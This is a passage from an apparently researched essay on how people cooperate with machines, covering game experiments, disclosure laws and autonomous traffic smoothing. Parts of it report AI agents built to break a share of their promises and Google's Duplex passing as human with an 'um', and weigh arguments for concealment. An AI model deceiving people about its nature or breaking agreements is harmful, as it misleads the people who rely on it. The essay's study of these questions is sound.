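Perceived intelligence may explain more. Students rated the cooperative agents as fairer and more trustworthy than the fair agents, but less intelligent (−0.10 compared with 0.50, on a scale from −3 to 3). Ratings of intelligence predicted how much students cooperated, but ratings of trustworthiness did not. People may think an agent that never protects itself is foolish, and perhaps feel freer to take advantage of it. But the students rated the agents after the game, when those who had exploited an agent had a motive to call it stupid. The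 best predictor of cooperation by far was how much cooperation a student expected from the other students.

The groups also came from different cities. The fair agents played in Xi'an both times, while the cooperative agents played in Kunming with students who knew about them and in Taiyuan with students who didn't. No city had both kinds of agent, so some of the 13-point gap between them could come from differences between the students. Among students who didn't know about the agents, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant.

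A better test would keep the fair agents' instructions and messages the same and have a separate program make them break 0, 10 or 20% of their agreements at random. It would also include an agent that protects itself honestly, by declining to promise when it means to defect. If that agent did as well as the ones that break agreements, there would be no reason to make agents break their promises.

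The machine penalty can be removed in at least one way that doesn't involve copying human imperfections. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game, in which group members choose how much to pay into a shared pot. Letting players only reward or only punish one another raised cooperation with partners they took for machines but did not remove the penalty, whereas letting them do both removed it.

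### Copying people move for move

If human lapses made people readier to cooperate with a machine, a program that fully reproduced human play should do very well. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) built such a program for *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*. They had 1,847 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and told them truthfully whether the opponent was a person, a program that imitated people or a program that maximised its own payoff. For each game, the imitator picked one earlier human player at random. In each round, it made each choice as often as that player had in the same situation, so it reproduced the player's inconsistencies too.

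After every round, another followed with a fixed probability. Theory predicts that players will start by cooperating only if this probability exceeds

(g + l) / (1 + g + l)

where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating alone, both measured against what two players gain by cooperating rather than defecting. Here two cooperators got 90 points each, two defectors 40, a lone defector 120 and a lone cooperator nothing. So g is 30/50, l is 40/50 and the threshold is 0.58. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game:

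| Chance of another round | With a person | With the imitator | With the payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator played as people do, so the gap of 11 to 23 points between it and a person must come from people knowing it was a program. Copying people faithfully did not remove the machine penalty, at least in a game without conversation.

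The payoff maximiser never opened with cooperation at the two lower probabilities and always did at 85%, in line with the theory. People's own play became more regular in response, with their cooperation rising by 48 percentage points across the threshold, compared with 29 when they played with one another.

At 85%, people also took advantage of the program designed to maximise its payoff, earning 87 points a round to its 56. The imitator earned 63 and its human partners 66, so human-like play protected the machine's share, though the two sides together earned less. The payoff-maximising program probably earned less than the imitator because it had trained against the imitator, which reproduced how people treat other people, and then played against people who knew it was a machine.

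Designers who want human lapses can't get them simply by asking a language model. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open models with human players in a repeated game. Several models cooperated very steadily, and none consistently matched both people's level of cooperation and their response to a change of partner.

### Random moves that free a stuck group

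Random variation has better support, from a task where nobody gains by cheating. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online and placed them in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple, could change at any time, and saw only the colours of direct neighbours. The group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour. Everyone's bonus shrank over time and was gone after five minutes.

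Programs took three of the positions in most of the networks. Every 1.5 seconds, each program chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some programs instead picked one of the three colours at random in 10% or 30% of their decisions.

To see why that could help, suppose that Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple one. If Ann turns orange, she no longer clashes with Ben, but she now clashes with her orange neighbour, Carol. No single change reduces the number of clashes, so players who only try to reduce their own will stay as they are until time runs out. But if Ann turns orange anyway, though the move looks wrong, Carol, whose only other neighbour is purple, can then turn green, and no clashes remain.

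The supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, reports that all-human groups solved 20 of 30 networks in a median time of 232 seconds, with unsolved networks counted as 300 seconds.

| Position of the three programs | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 12 of 20, 171 s | 17 of 20, 103 s | 10 of 20, 298 s |
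| Chosen at random | 9 of 20, 300 s | 11 of 20, 269 s | 10 of 20, 297 s |
| Least connected | 10 of 20, 267 s | 13 of 20, 159 s | 14 of 20, 71 s |

Only the programs with 10% randomness in the most connected positions did significantly better than people alone (p = 0.015). This was one of nine comparisons, and the result remains significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons only when the analysis accounts for how hard each network was. The low median in the bottom right corner is another reason not to assume that 10% randomness in central positions reliably helps.

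The programs changed how people played with one another. Programs with no randomness made the people in the network steadier too, and the group got stuck more easily. Programs with 30% randomness unsettled everyone. At 10%, they made well-connected people a little more variable and the others less so, and clashes cleared up even between people who had no program as a neighbour.

This noise came from a random number generator, at a rate that didn't depend on tiredness, mood or the difficulty of the choice, so it didn't copy anything human. People in all-human groups already made moves that increased their clashes about 4% of the time, and this was often not enough.

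Randomness helped programs that could see only their neighbours, but a program that knew the solution could have done without it. In 20 more networks, Shirado and Christakis gave three of the most connected positions fixed colours that they knew fitted a complete solution. These groups solved 18 of the 20, with a median time of 133 seconds, not significantly different from the result with the noisy programs.

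People were less satisfied with noisy neighbours than with steady ones, even though the 10% programs helped them win. The benefit may not depend on hiding the programs. When the researchers marked the programs with a "B" in 20 matched networks, the typical time was 153 seconds, compared with 103 seconds when they were unmarked. The difference was not significant, but 20 pairs are too few to rule out a real slowdown.

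How far the result extends to other groups is uncertain. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, found in simulations that the benefit depends on the population and on how designers build in the randomness. Gächter, in a commentary on the original experiment, suggested that the method could help find the right level and location of noise for other networks. Randomness is a remedy for coordination games rather than social dilemmas, where the problem is the temptation to defect, which a random defection doesn't remove.

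### Apologies, stories and a gender

Most of the evidence on displayed weakness comes from studies of conversation. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) put 153 people in groups of three with a small humanoid robot. Each group played 30 rounds of a game in which every member had to complete a stretch of railway on a tablet. After each round the robot kept silent, made a factual remark or made a vulnerable one, such as an apology for its mistake, a bad joke or a personal story.

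People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds each, compared with 124 seconds in groups with the factual robot and 120 in groups with the silent one. They spent most of the extra time talking to each other, and they described their groups as more positive and more fun.

The researchers made every player, human or robot, fail in exactly two rounds, so the robot failed equally often whatever it said afterwards. The benefit therefore came from how the robot talked, not how often it failed. Its remarks also mixed apology with humour and stories, so the admissions of error may not have caused the benefit. Because the failures were fixed in advance, the experiment could not show whether the groups that talked more would have played better.

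Surface features are an easier way to make a machine seem human, but Wang and colleagues report that faces and emotional expressions had little effect on cooperation in earlier studies. Giving a machine a gender does affect cooperation, but people then apply their gender prejudices to it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. Participants cooperated with 59% of the partners labelled female and 40% of those labelled male.

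Participants also said what they expected each partner to do. Going by the published percentages, they defected while expecting cooperation in about 20% of encounters with partners labelled female, compared with 11% for those labelled male. This exploitation was most common against AI partners labelled female. A company that gives its assistant a woman's name may encourage some cooperation and some abuse. Cui and Yasseri (2026) found a similar bias in how people reacted to AI managers, with more negative reactions to the same decision to deny a bonus when the manager was labelled female.

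### Faults outside the laboratory

A player who picks a wrong colour loses a few seconds and can change it back. The 10% programs made a random choice every 15 seconds on average, which people would not accept in a car's steering. Randomness could still be useful on the road for choices that are safe either way, such as how long a car waits before moving when several have stopped for one another. Two identical cars that both wait exactly one second will start and stop together, but with random waits one would soon start before the other.

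There is no similarly harmless way for a machine to copy human errors of skill. None of these experiments found that people worked better with a machine that had been made less competent, and Siu and colleagues found that Hanabi players disliked partners that made plainly bad moves. Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines* concludes that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, and that they are more forgiving of humans in accidents. A self-driving car that misjudged a gap exactly as a human driver would might therefore be blamed more than the driver.

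Another objection to planned lapses of cooperation is that they deceive people. The fair agents were not told to break promises, but a company that used them knowing that they break one in ten would be choosing to have promises broken. Experts who read the agents' reasoning thought the agents mostly broke their word out of caution or a dislike of unequal results. This makes the lapses easier to understand, but a student who kept her side of the agreement still got 10 points instead of 70.

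The objection doesn't apply to random colours, because choosing a colour creates no expectations. It applies to displays of weakness only when they are false. A car that slows down because its sensors can't make out an object gives other drivers useful information, but one that hesitates in order to look modest misleads them. The robot's displays in the railway game were false, since it apologised for failures that the researchers had staged and reminisced about a football team it had never played in.

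Deliberate variation also makes real faults harder to find. Suppose a fault makes an agent break an extra 5% of its promises. If the agent is designed to keep every promise, a single broken one reveals the fault, and an inspector has an 80% chance of seeing one within 32 promises. If it is designed to break 10%, the inspector has to distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 10%. She needs to check about 250 promises to have the same 80% chance of detecting the fault, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The company could log the deliberate lapses so that she could subtract them, but she would need access to the log and a reason to think it was accurate.

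## Should a machine say that it is a machine?

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that telephones businesses to make bookings for its user. In one recording it called a hair salon and said, "Um, I'm looking for something on May 3rd." When the receptionist asked it to wait a second, it answered "Mm-hmm." The program never identified itself as a machine. Intagliata recalls in *Bots Outperform Humans if They Impersonate Us* how much criticism Google got for that. The company later said it would launch Duplex only with "disclosure built in".

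Critics called Duplex deceitful, and its "um" gave them good grounds. A small noise is useful on the telephone because it shows that a reply is coming, but a beep would do that too. An "um" also gives the receptionist a reason to believe that a person is calling, so Duplex both left out the fact that it was a machine and gave evidence that it was human.

Disclosure might have had a price of its own. The receptionist could have hung up.

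### What the label costs

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured this price in a game. In the winter before the Duplex demonstration, 698 people in the United States and Canada played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner. The partner was either another person or S++, the algorithm that Crandall and colleagues tested. The researchers lied to about half of the participants about which it was:

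| | Told that the partner was a person | Told that the partner was a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was a person** | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| **Partner was a program** | 160 participants | 188 participants |

Crossing the truth with the label separates the effect of what a partner does from the effect of what people believe it to be.

Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with other people, mainly because cooperation between people declined as the game went on, while cooperation with the program stayed steady. But participants who believed they were playing with a program cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not the belief was true. People therefore cooperated more with a program they mistook for a person than with a real person, but less with one they knew was a program. That second gap closed only late in the game, when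 cooperation between people had fallen to the same level.

The label made no clear difference in the first round. By the second, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a partner labelled a person as with one labelled a program, after adjusting for the partner's previous behaviour. The gap lasted through round 50, so experience with a cooperative program did not eliminate it.

To test an honest remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 further participants that their partner was a program and that people seem to do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had received no advice.

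Part of the ten points may be due to the algorithm. People defected more often against the openly artificial version, so S++ lowered its aspiration level further and tried less hard to reach mutual cooperation. An algorithm that kept trying for longer might have lost less by disclosing that it was a machine, though the experiment did not test one.

### When the machine decides for somebody else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied a case closer to today's software agents. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five short games online, and an early version of ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decision. The other player was a real person who received the resulting money. In the versions where participants knew about the AI, they made separate choices for when the person decided and when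 ChatGPT did.

| Participants' choice | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Named the most popular of five planets | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when splitting 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

(In the planet game, both players earn more if they name the same one.)

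Labelling a partner as a machine reduced players' goodwill in every game, even though a human stood to lose by it. Each player gave answers for both kinds of partner, which probably encouraged them to distinguish between the two, so the gaps may be larger than if they had met only one kind. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own personality, by answering seven questions about themselves, did not restore the other side's goodwill.

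A further group did not know whether the person or ChatGPT was deciding. They treated their partner much as the others treated a person, even though they expected plenty of delegation. Players actually handed over 41% of their decisions. Voluntary labelling therefore puts a company that discloses that its agent is a machine at a disadvantage to competitors that do not.

Less goodwill did not always lower earnings. Average expected earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt were higher with ChatGPT than without it, because it cooperated every time. They were lower in the planet game, because ChatGPT rarely named the popular planet. In that game, it was useful for people to know that their partner was a machine, since the human custom was a poor guide to its choice, but they had no way of telling which planet to name instead.

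### Can the cost be repaired?

Players in those two experiments could not talk to their partner, but most of Anwar and Georgalos's 234 participants could. Each participant played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after every round. Participants read in the instructions whether their partner was an AI chatbot or a person.

| Partner | Conversation | Participants | How often they cooperated |
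|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One exchange of messages did nearly all the work. The payoffs help to explain why. Two cooperators got 30 points each per round and two defectors 17, while a lone defector got 37 and a lone cooperator nothing. Suppose a player is deciding between always defecting and cooperating until her partner defects, and believes that her partner is following one of the same two plans. These are her expected points for a whole game:

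| | Partner cooperates until crossed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates until crossed** | 150 | 68 |
| **She always defects** | 105 | 85 |

If p is the probability that her partner is the cooperating kind, cooperating is worth more when

45p > 17(1 − p)

which means when p is above 27%. A short message does not have to remove much doubt to get her over that line. In a game of a single round, by contrast, defecting pays more whatever she believes, and a message can work only by making her feel bound by what she has said.

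Doubt was only part of the problem. GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating, even when nobody could talk, but in those silent games people cooperated with it only half the time. When cooperation broke down there, the human had almost always defected first. Conversation probably also led people to make promises that they were reluctant to break. Human and AI players together acted on their offers of conditional cooperation at least 94% of the time when those offers were tested, but carried out only half of their threats.

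It would be going too far to conclude that the label costs nothing once people can talk. GPT-5.2 was a more reliable partner than a person, so it could have suffered a penalty for being a machine and still come out ahead. Showing that the penalty had gone would take Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' design with conversation added, so that the same partner carried both labels. Anwar and Georgalos also had no human pairs who played in silence, and they ran the silent games with GPT-5.2 at a different university from the ones with conversation. (A gap of 35 points is too wide for the choice of university to be a likely explanation.)

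Talking is not enough by itself either. Wang and colleagues' students exchanged messages with every agent, but they cooperated with an agent about as much as with people only when it was "fair". Another remedy is to combine rewards and punishments, as Makovi and colleagues did.

The disadvantage of disclosure varies with the setting and seems to shrink when people can make an agreement or enforce one. Telling people to ignore the label did not help. At a junction, people and machines cannot talk and usually do not meet again, so a known machine has the least chance of overcoming the disadvantage there. In other settings, the label may even help. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they need not worry about its feelings.

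### Nobody can agree to be fooled just now

The argument for allowing machines to conceal what they are is that people might choose to be deceived. If people know that they cooperate less well with machines that disclose what they are, and they care enough about the results to put up with deception, then a machine that passes as a person gives them what they want. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where the jury gives up information that would bias it and the orchestra gets better players.

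Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Intagliata that the people who would be deceived have to make that choice, or the practice would violate their autonomy and dignity. But they can't make it during the interaction, because a program that asks permission to pass as a person reveals that it isn't one. They would have to agree beforehand to a general policy, without knowing when it was being applied to them.

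Unlike the receptionist who took the Duplex call, a juror at a blind audition knows that something is being hidden from her, and what it is. Blind auditions also treat musicians more fairly, but as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge, nobody owes fairness to a booking program. The only argument for concealment is therefore efficiency, which may not benefit the person deceived. In this case, the caller saves the time, not the receptionist.

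A closer equivalent of the screen would be a general notice that any caller may be a person or a machine. The uncertain participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment knew that ChatGPT might be deciding, so nobody lied to them, and they were no less cooperative than people who knew that they faced a human. If this held outside the laboratory, a notice would provide most of the benefit of concealment without deception. It may not hold for long, since people who keep finding out afterwards that they were talking to a machine will presumably stop giving callers the benefit of the doubt. The notice would also excuse a program only for not saying that it is a machine, so one that said "um" to seem human would still be misleading people who had read it.

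### Making machines sound like machines

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan want machines' voices to be easy to tell from human ones, unlike Duplex's. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they propose that every talking machine pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that produced the Daleks' voices in the television series *Doctor Who*. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone, adding frequencies that give it a metallic buzz. Where the voice has a 200-hertz component, for example, a 30-hertz tone adds components at 170 and 230 hertz. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard tone between 30 and 80 hertz, at a strength of at least 20%.

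Somebody who picks up the phone halfway through a call has missed a spoken announcement, but can still hear a buzz that runs throughout the machine's speech, whatever the language. The buzz also doesn't limit how fluently the machine can talk.

Several readers of Schneier's blog who listened to the samples thought they sounded like a bad connection, not a robot. Others found them tiring, and one who is hard of hearing could barely follow the stronger version. Some preferred a flat delivery, or having the machine introduce itself as a machine. If the sound does not make people think of a robot, they will have to learn what it means, and until they do, it only makes the voice harder to listen to.

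Schneier and Raghavan concede that criminals will not use the device, but they expect most artificial speech to come from the voice services of large companies, which could all adopt a standard. Marking those companies' machines would also affect how listeners judge unmarked voices. Suppose that of 100 callers, 60 are people, 35 are companies' machines and 5 are scammers' machines, and they all sound human. A listener who assumes that she is talking to a person is right 60% of the time. If the companies' machines start to buzz, she is right on about 92% of the remaining calls. She will naturally come to trust human-sounding voices more, although the share of them that belong to scammers has risen from 5% to about 8%. The standard would still be worth having if it prevented enough confusion on the other 35 calls, but it would need to come with a warning that a voice without the buzz may still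 be a machine.

Mustafa Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft AI in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, worries that people can know they are talking to a program and still come to believe that it is conscious. They may grow dependent on it, and some will campaign for its rights, which he regards as a dangerous distraction from the welfare of people and animals. A label at the start of the conversation doesn't address this. Suleyman therefore wants AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and doesn't claim to feel shame, jealousy or suffering. He would also build in moments that break the illusion and remind people of the system's limits.

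His case depends on current systems not being conscious. He says there is no evidence that they are, and if he is right, a program that denies having feelings is accurate. If systems ever became conscious, a program built to deny having feelings would give false information about itself, which disclosure is supposed to prevent. He also admits that good memory, fluent language and a distinct personality, which he lists among the things that make a system seem conscious, also make an assistant useful.

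Claims to have feelings are easier to give up. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that, to cooperate with GPT-5.2, their participants needed only the chance to agree on a rule with a partner that kept to it, not emotional language or human-like touches. They did not test a warmer version, which might have increased cooperation, though it was already high.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with one by the time the interaction begins. The duty does not apply where this is obvious, or to certain systems that the law authorises for detecting crime. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the legal-news site Mondaq (2026).

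The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the article. A telephone assistant should say at the start that it is an AI. Playing a tone, calling the program an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough. Nor is a general statement that a website's services use AI, so a company could not rely on a general notice equivalent to the audition screen. One clear announcement is usually enough, but companion programs and AI financial advisers will probably have to repeat it, and any system has to disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks.

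The Commission requires more of agents that book, buy or negotiate, which must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. This makes it possible to hold somebody responsible. It probably won't increase cooperation much, since participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study knew that ChatGPT was acting for a real person and still treated it worse.

The safest reading is that a European company must still announce that its assistant is a machine even if it gives the assistant a robotic voice, such as a Dalek's. The Commission counts a robotic voice as one sign that people are dealing with a machine, as does the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*. But the Commission accepts that this is obvious only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. If the audience includes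 children or people with dementia, few voices will meet that standard.

(Researchers may go on deceiving people. Systems that serve only scientific research are exempt, and one of the Commission's own examples is a study of whether people can tell an AI's speech from a person's.)

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. A clear disclosure removes the liability. The law barely covers a program that hides what it is simply because people then cooperate more, which is the case Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied.

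Neither law was written with traffic in mind. The Commission counts an exchange of physical actions as interaction, which could describe a car and a pedestrian working out who goes first, but its examples are systems such as chatbots, humanoid robots and robotic pets.

### Turquoise lamps

Some Mercedes-Benz cars use turquoise lamps in the headlights, tail lights and wing mirrors to show that a machine is driving. The lamps stay lit for as long as the car is being driven by Drive Pilot, a system the company sells that can take over in some conditions. The person behind the wheel may then do something else but must be ready to take back control. Mercedes-Benz chose turquoise partly because people are unlikely to confuse it with a car's other lights.

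So far, the rules on lamps that signal automated driving vary by jurisdiction. The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) describes an experimental permit for studying how other road users respond to the lamps. Nevada allowed them on production cars of the 2026 model year, according to Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why*. German authorities have approved them for testing until July 2028, as EMobility+'s *Mercedes-Benz Becomes First Automaker Approved for Special Marker Lights for Automated Driving* (2025) reports.

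The United Nations is drafting a regulation on marker lamps for automated driving systems (ADS). A September 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would put the lamps at the front and rear, with side lamps optional. They would shine steadily, dim at night, and go out on whichever side the indicator is flashing. The draft specifies how the lamps must work on cars that have them, and GlobalAutoRegs notes a tentative clause that would let countries ban them.

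The case for the lamps is strongest for cars like these, which have somebody in the driver's seat. Anyone can see that an empty Waymo covered in sensors has no driver. A pedestrian looking at a Mercedes sees a man behind the wheel. If he is watching a film, she may wait for a nod that never comes, or take his glance in her direction as a sign that he has seen her. Police officers also need to know whether a driver with a phone in his hand is breaking the law. According to the United Nations proposal, the lamps would help emergency vehicles get through and make the public more accepting of automated cars. People also cannot learn how automated cars behave unless they can tell when they have met one.

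However, some people will probably take advantage of a machine that identifies itself. In a field experiment mentioned earlier, drivers treated automated cars differently only when they could recognise them by sight, and a turquoise lamp makes them easy to recognise from far away. The games also suggest this, since the label did the most harm where people could neither talk nor enforce an agreement. This objection is weaker for a Waymo, which people can already recognise, than for a Mercedes that would otherwise pass as an ordinary car.

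A less familiar problem is that the lamp shows that a computer is driving but not whose computer it is. Agents covered by the Commission's guidelines have to disclose whom they act for, and a lamp can't show this. Suppose nine in ten marked cars in a city always stop for pedestrians, while the tenth, from another maker, is programmed on the assumption that pedestrians will wait. People will learn from the nine that a turquoise lamp means they can step out, which makes the tenth car more dangerous than it would be without a lamp. A common lamp would be much more useful if the makers also agreed on how the cars should behave in some situations.

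The light can also change in the middle of an encounter. If the driver takes over as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the lamps go out, and the pedestrian has to start again with a human driver. It is still better for her to know who is driving, provided that she notices the change.

*ADS Marker Lamps* reports high interest and positive feedback from customers Mercedes-Benz asked about the lamps. But customers are mostly the people inside the car, who benefit when the police can see that they are allowed to look away from the road. Their feedback doesn't show whether the lamps help anybody outside. Researchers could test that by adapting the laboratory experiment of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues to the road, sending out the same model of car with the lamps on or off and with a computer or a person driving. This would separate people's reaction to the lamps from their reaction to the driving.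 It would also mean showing pedestrians false signals in real traffic, and asking for their consent first would spoil the experiment.

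## What can a minority of machines do to the behaviour of everyone else?

A marker lamp affects how people treat the car carrying it. Machines can also change how people treat one another and how traffic moves among cars that never come near a machine. The clearest benefit of this kind so far comes from cars that drive differently from the people around them.

### How a tap on the brakes becomes a jam

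Motorway traffic sometimes comes to a standstill with no accident, roadworks or junction ahead. Daniel Work, an engineer at Vanderbilt University, describes the cause in an account published by the Council on Competitiveness: each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front. In more detail, it goes like this:

1. A driver taps the brakes and slows by 1 metre per second.
2. The driver behind reacts about a second late. Until she brakes, she is going faster than the car ahead, so the gap between them shrinks.
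3. To get the gap back, she has to go more slowly than that car for a while. Her lowest speed is therefore lower than that of the driver who first braked.
4. The driver behind her does the same, starting from a larger disturbance.
5. Cars leave the front of the slow patch while others join at the back, so the patch travels backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave.

Suppose one driver slows by 1 metre per second, and each driver behind slows by 10% more than the one ahead. The 20th driver back slows by 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 metres per second. If the traffic was moving at 30 metres per second, the 36th driver back has to stop.

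A car can weaken a wave of slowing traffic by keeping a longer gap and driving at the traffic's average speed, so that the gap varies while the car's speed hardly changes. If the car passes on only a tenth of the slowing it meets, the next 24 drivers will amplify that slowing back to about its original size. On these figures, one such car in 25 would stop the wave from growing.

### One car on a ring

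Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 human-driven cars on a circular track 260 metres round and asked the drivers to follow the car ahead and catch up if a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every run. The researchers let them continue for at least 45 seconds, then had one car drive differently.

In one run, a program held that car to a speed chosen by an observer and slowed only when the car ahead was too close. In another, a trained human driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In a third, a program calculated the speed by averaging the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares traffic during the wave with traffic during the best period of control.

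| Control of the one car | Variation in speed (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Hard braking per vehicle per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, speed chosen by observer | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | −43% | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14% |
| Trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | −22% | 9.50 → 2.27 | +10% |
| Program, speed from its own average | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | −28% | 9.66 → 2.47 | −3% |

The top row overstates the program's benefit because it shows the best of several periods. When the observer later returned to the same speed setting, the fuel saving was 32%. The gain in cars per hour is also doubtful, since the highest rate in that run came after a human driver had taken back control. The evidence for smoother flow is much stronger. Traffic flowed more smoothly in all three runs, and when the observer set the speed slightly too high, the car caught up with the traffic ahead and a wave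 returned.

The trained driver's success shows that the benefit comes from a way of driving, not from automation itself. Few people drive this way, because it takes practice and patience, but a manufacturer can build it into every car it sells. Manufacturers can also install systems that drive worse, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and can produce traffic waves of its own. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports road tests in which cars changing lanes with computer assistance commonly made nearby cars slow down enough to start a wave.

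### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on a road where, unlike on a one-lane ring, drivers can change lanes. They used Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville with four to five lanes in each direction. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how people steered 100 cars through the morning rush while software controlled the speed. Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras followed all the traffic. A central program sent each car a target speed, and a second program in each car adjusted to the vehicle ahead (*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*). The researchers had expected the controlled cars to be 1–3% of the traffic, but Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page puts the share at about 5%.

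*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed result, which concerns one controlled car and one traffic wave. In the car's lane, the variance of speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. The same wave passed undiminished through a lane with no controlled car. The effect faded after about 600 metres, and across the full 1,400 metres behind the car, variance was 5% higher than ahead of it.

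Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 52% reduction in variance is a reduction of about 31% in standard deviation, the measure used for the ring, where the reductions were 50–81%. The effect was therefore weaker on the open road, but one car still smoothed the traffic for several hundred metres behind it.

Jang and colleagues had no comparable traffic without controlled cars against which to judge the whole fleet. Bad weather kept the cars off the road on the Tuesday, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a fair comparison anyway, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. On the Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than at 300–600 metres.

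Vehicles close behind a controlled car also used less fuel per second. But they were moving more slowly, because the controlled cars held back to open gaps, and slower cars may burn less fuel per second without using less per mile. Alexandre Bayen, who led the project, had told Fortune (2022) that he expected energy use to fall by 10% with less than 5% of cars equipped. In simulation, equipping 4% of cars raised fuel economy by 9.1%, but the preliminary road results neither confirm nor refute that figure.

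### Drivers who fill the gap

The gap that a controlled car leaves to absorb a traffic wave also gives other drivers room to cut in. Cutting in uses up the space and may make the controlled car brake, which starts a new disturbance. In the Nashville experiment, a close cut-in could switch the controller off, and the person at the wheel then had to rebuild the gap manually. *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023), an INFORMS article by members of the team, reports that large gaps could also anger other drivers and that the team adjusted the software daily to keep the cars "socially acceptable". One controller had to close any gap that exceeded a set maximum. The cars were designed to drive unlike people, but they could do so only as far as people tolerated it.

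*Do cut-ins matter* (2020) uses simulations of typical cut-ins, taken from recordings of real traffic, to compare their harm with that of ordinary human driving. The way people follow one another increased oscillations by about 156%, while extra cut-ins increased them by 77%. If these figures are right, a patient car does more good than harm even when it attracts drivers into its lane.

Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, also uses a model but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, human drivers know that an automated car will always brake for them, and they expect a human driver to hold speed. So they will cut into some gaps ahead of an automated car that they would not enter ahead of a person. The resulting braking lowers the road's capacity, most of all when about 45% of cars are automated.

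The peak comes near the middle because each such cut-in needs a human driver to make it and an automated car to give way. If a share p of cars is automated and they mix at random, the number of these encounters is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 5%, 0.25 when it is 45% and 0.09 when it is 90%. The danger would therefore peak at a much higher share of automated cars than today's. But Song's model assumes that human drivers exploit automated cars, and real drivers do so less consistently. Alhuraish and colleagues found that people left smaller gaps ahead of Waymos on average, but that the very closest cut-ins were rarer there.

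### Taking the longer road

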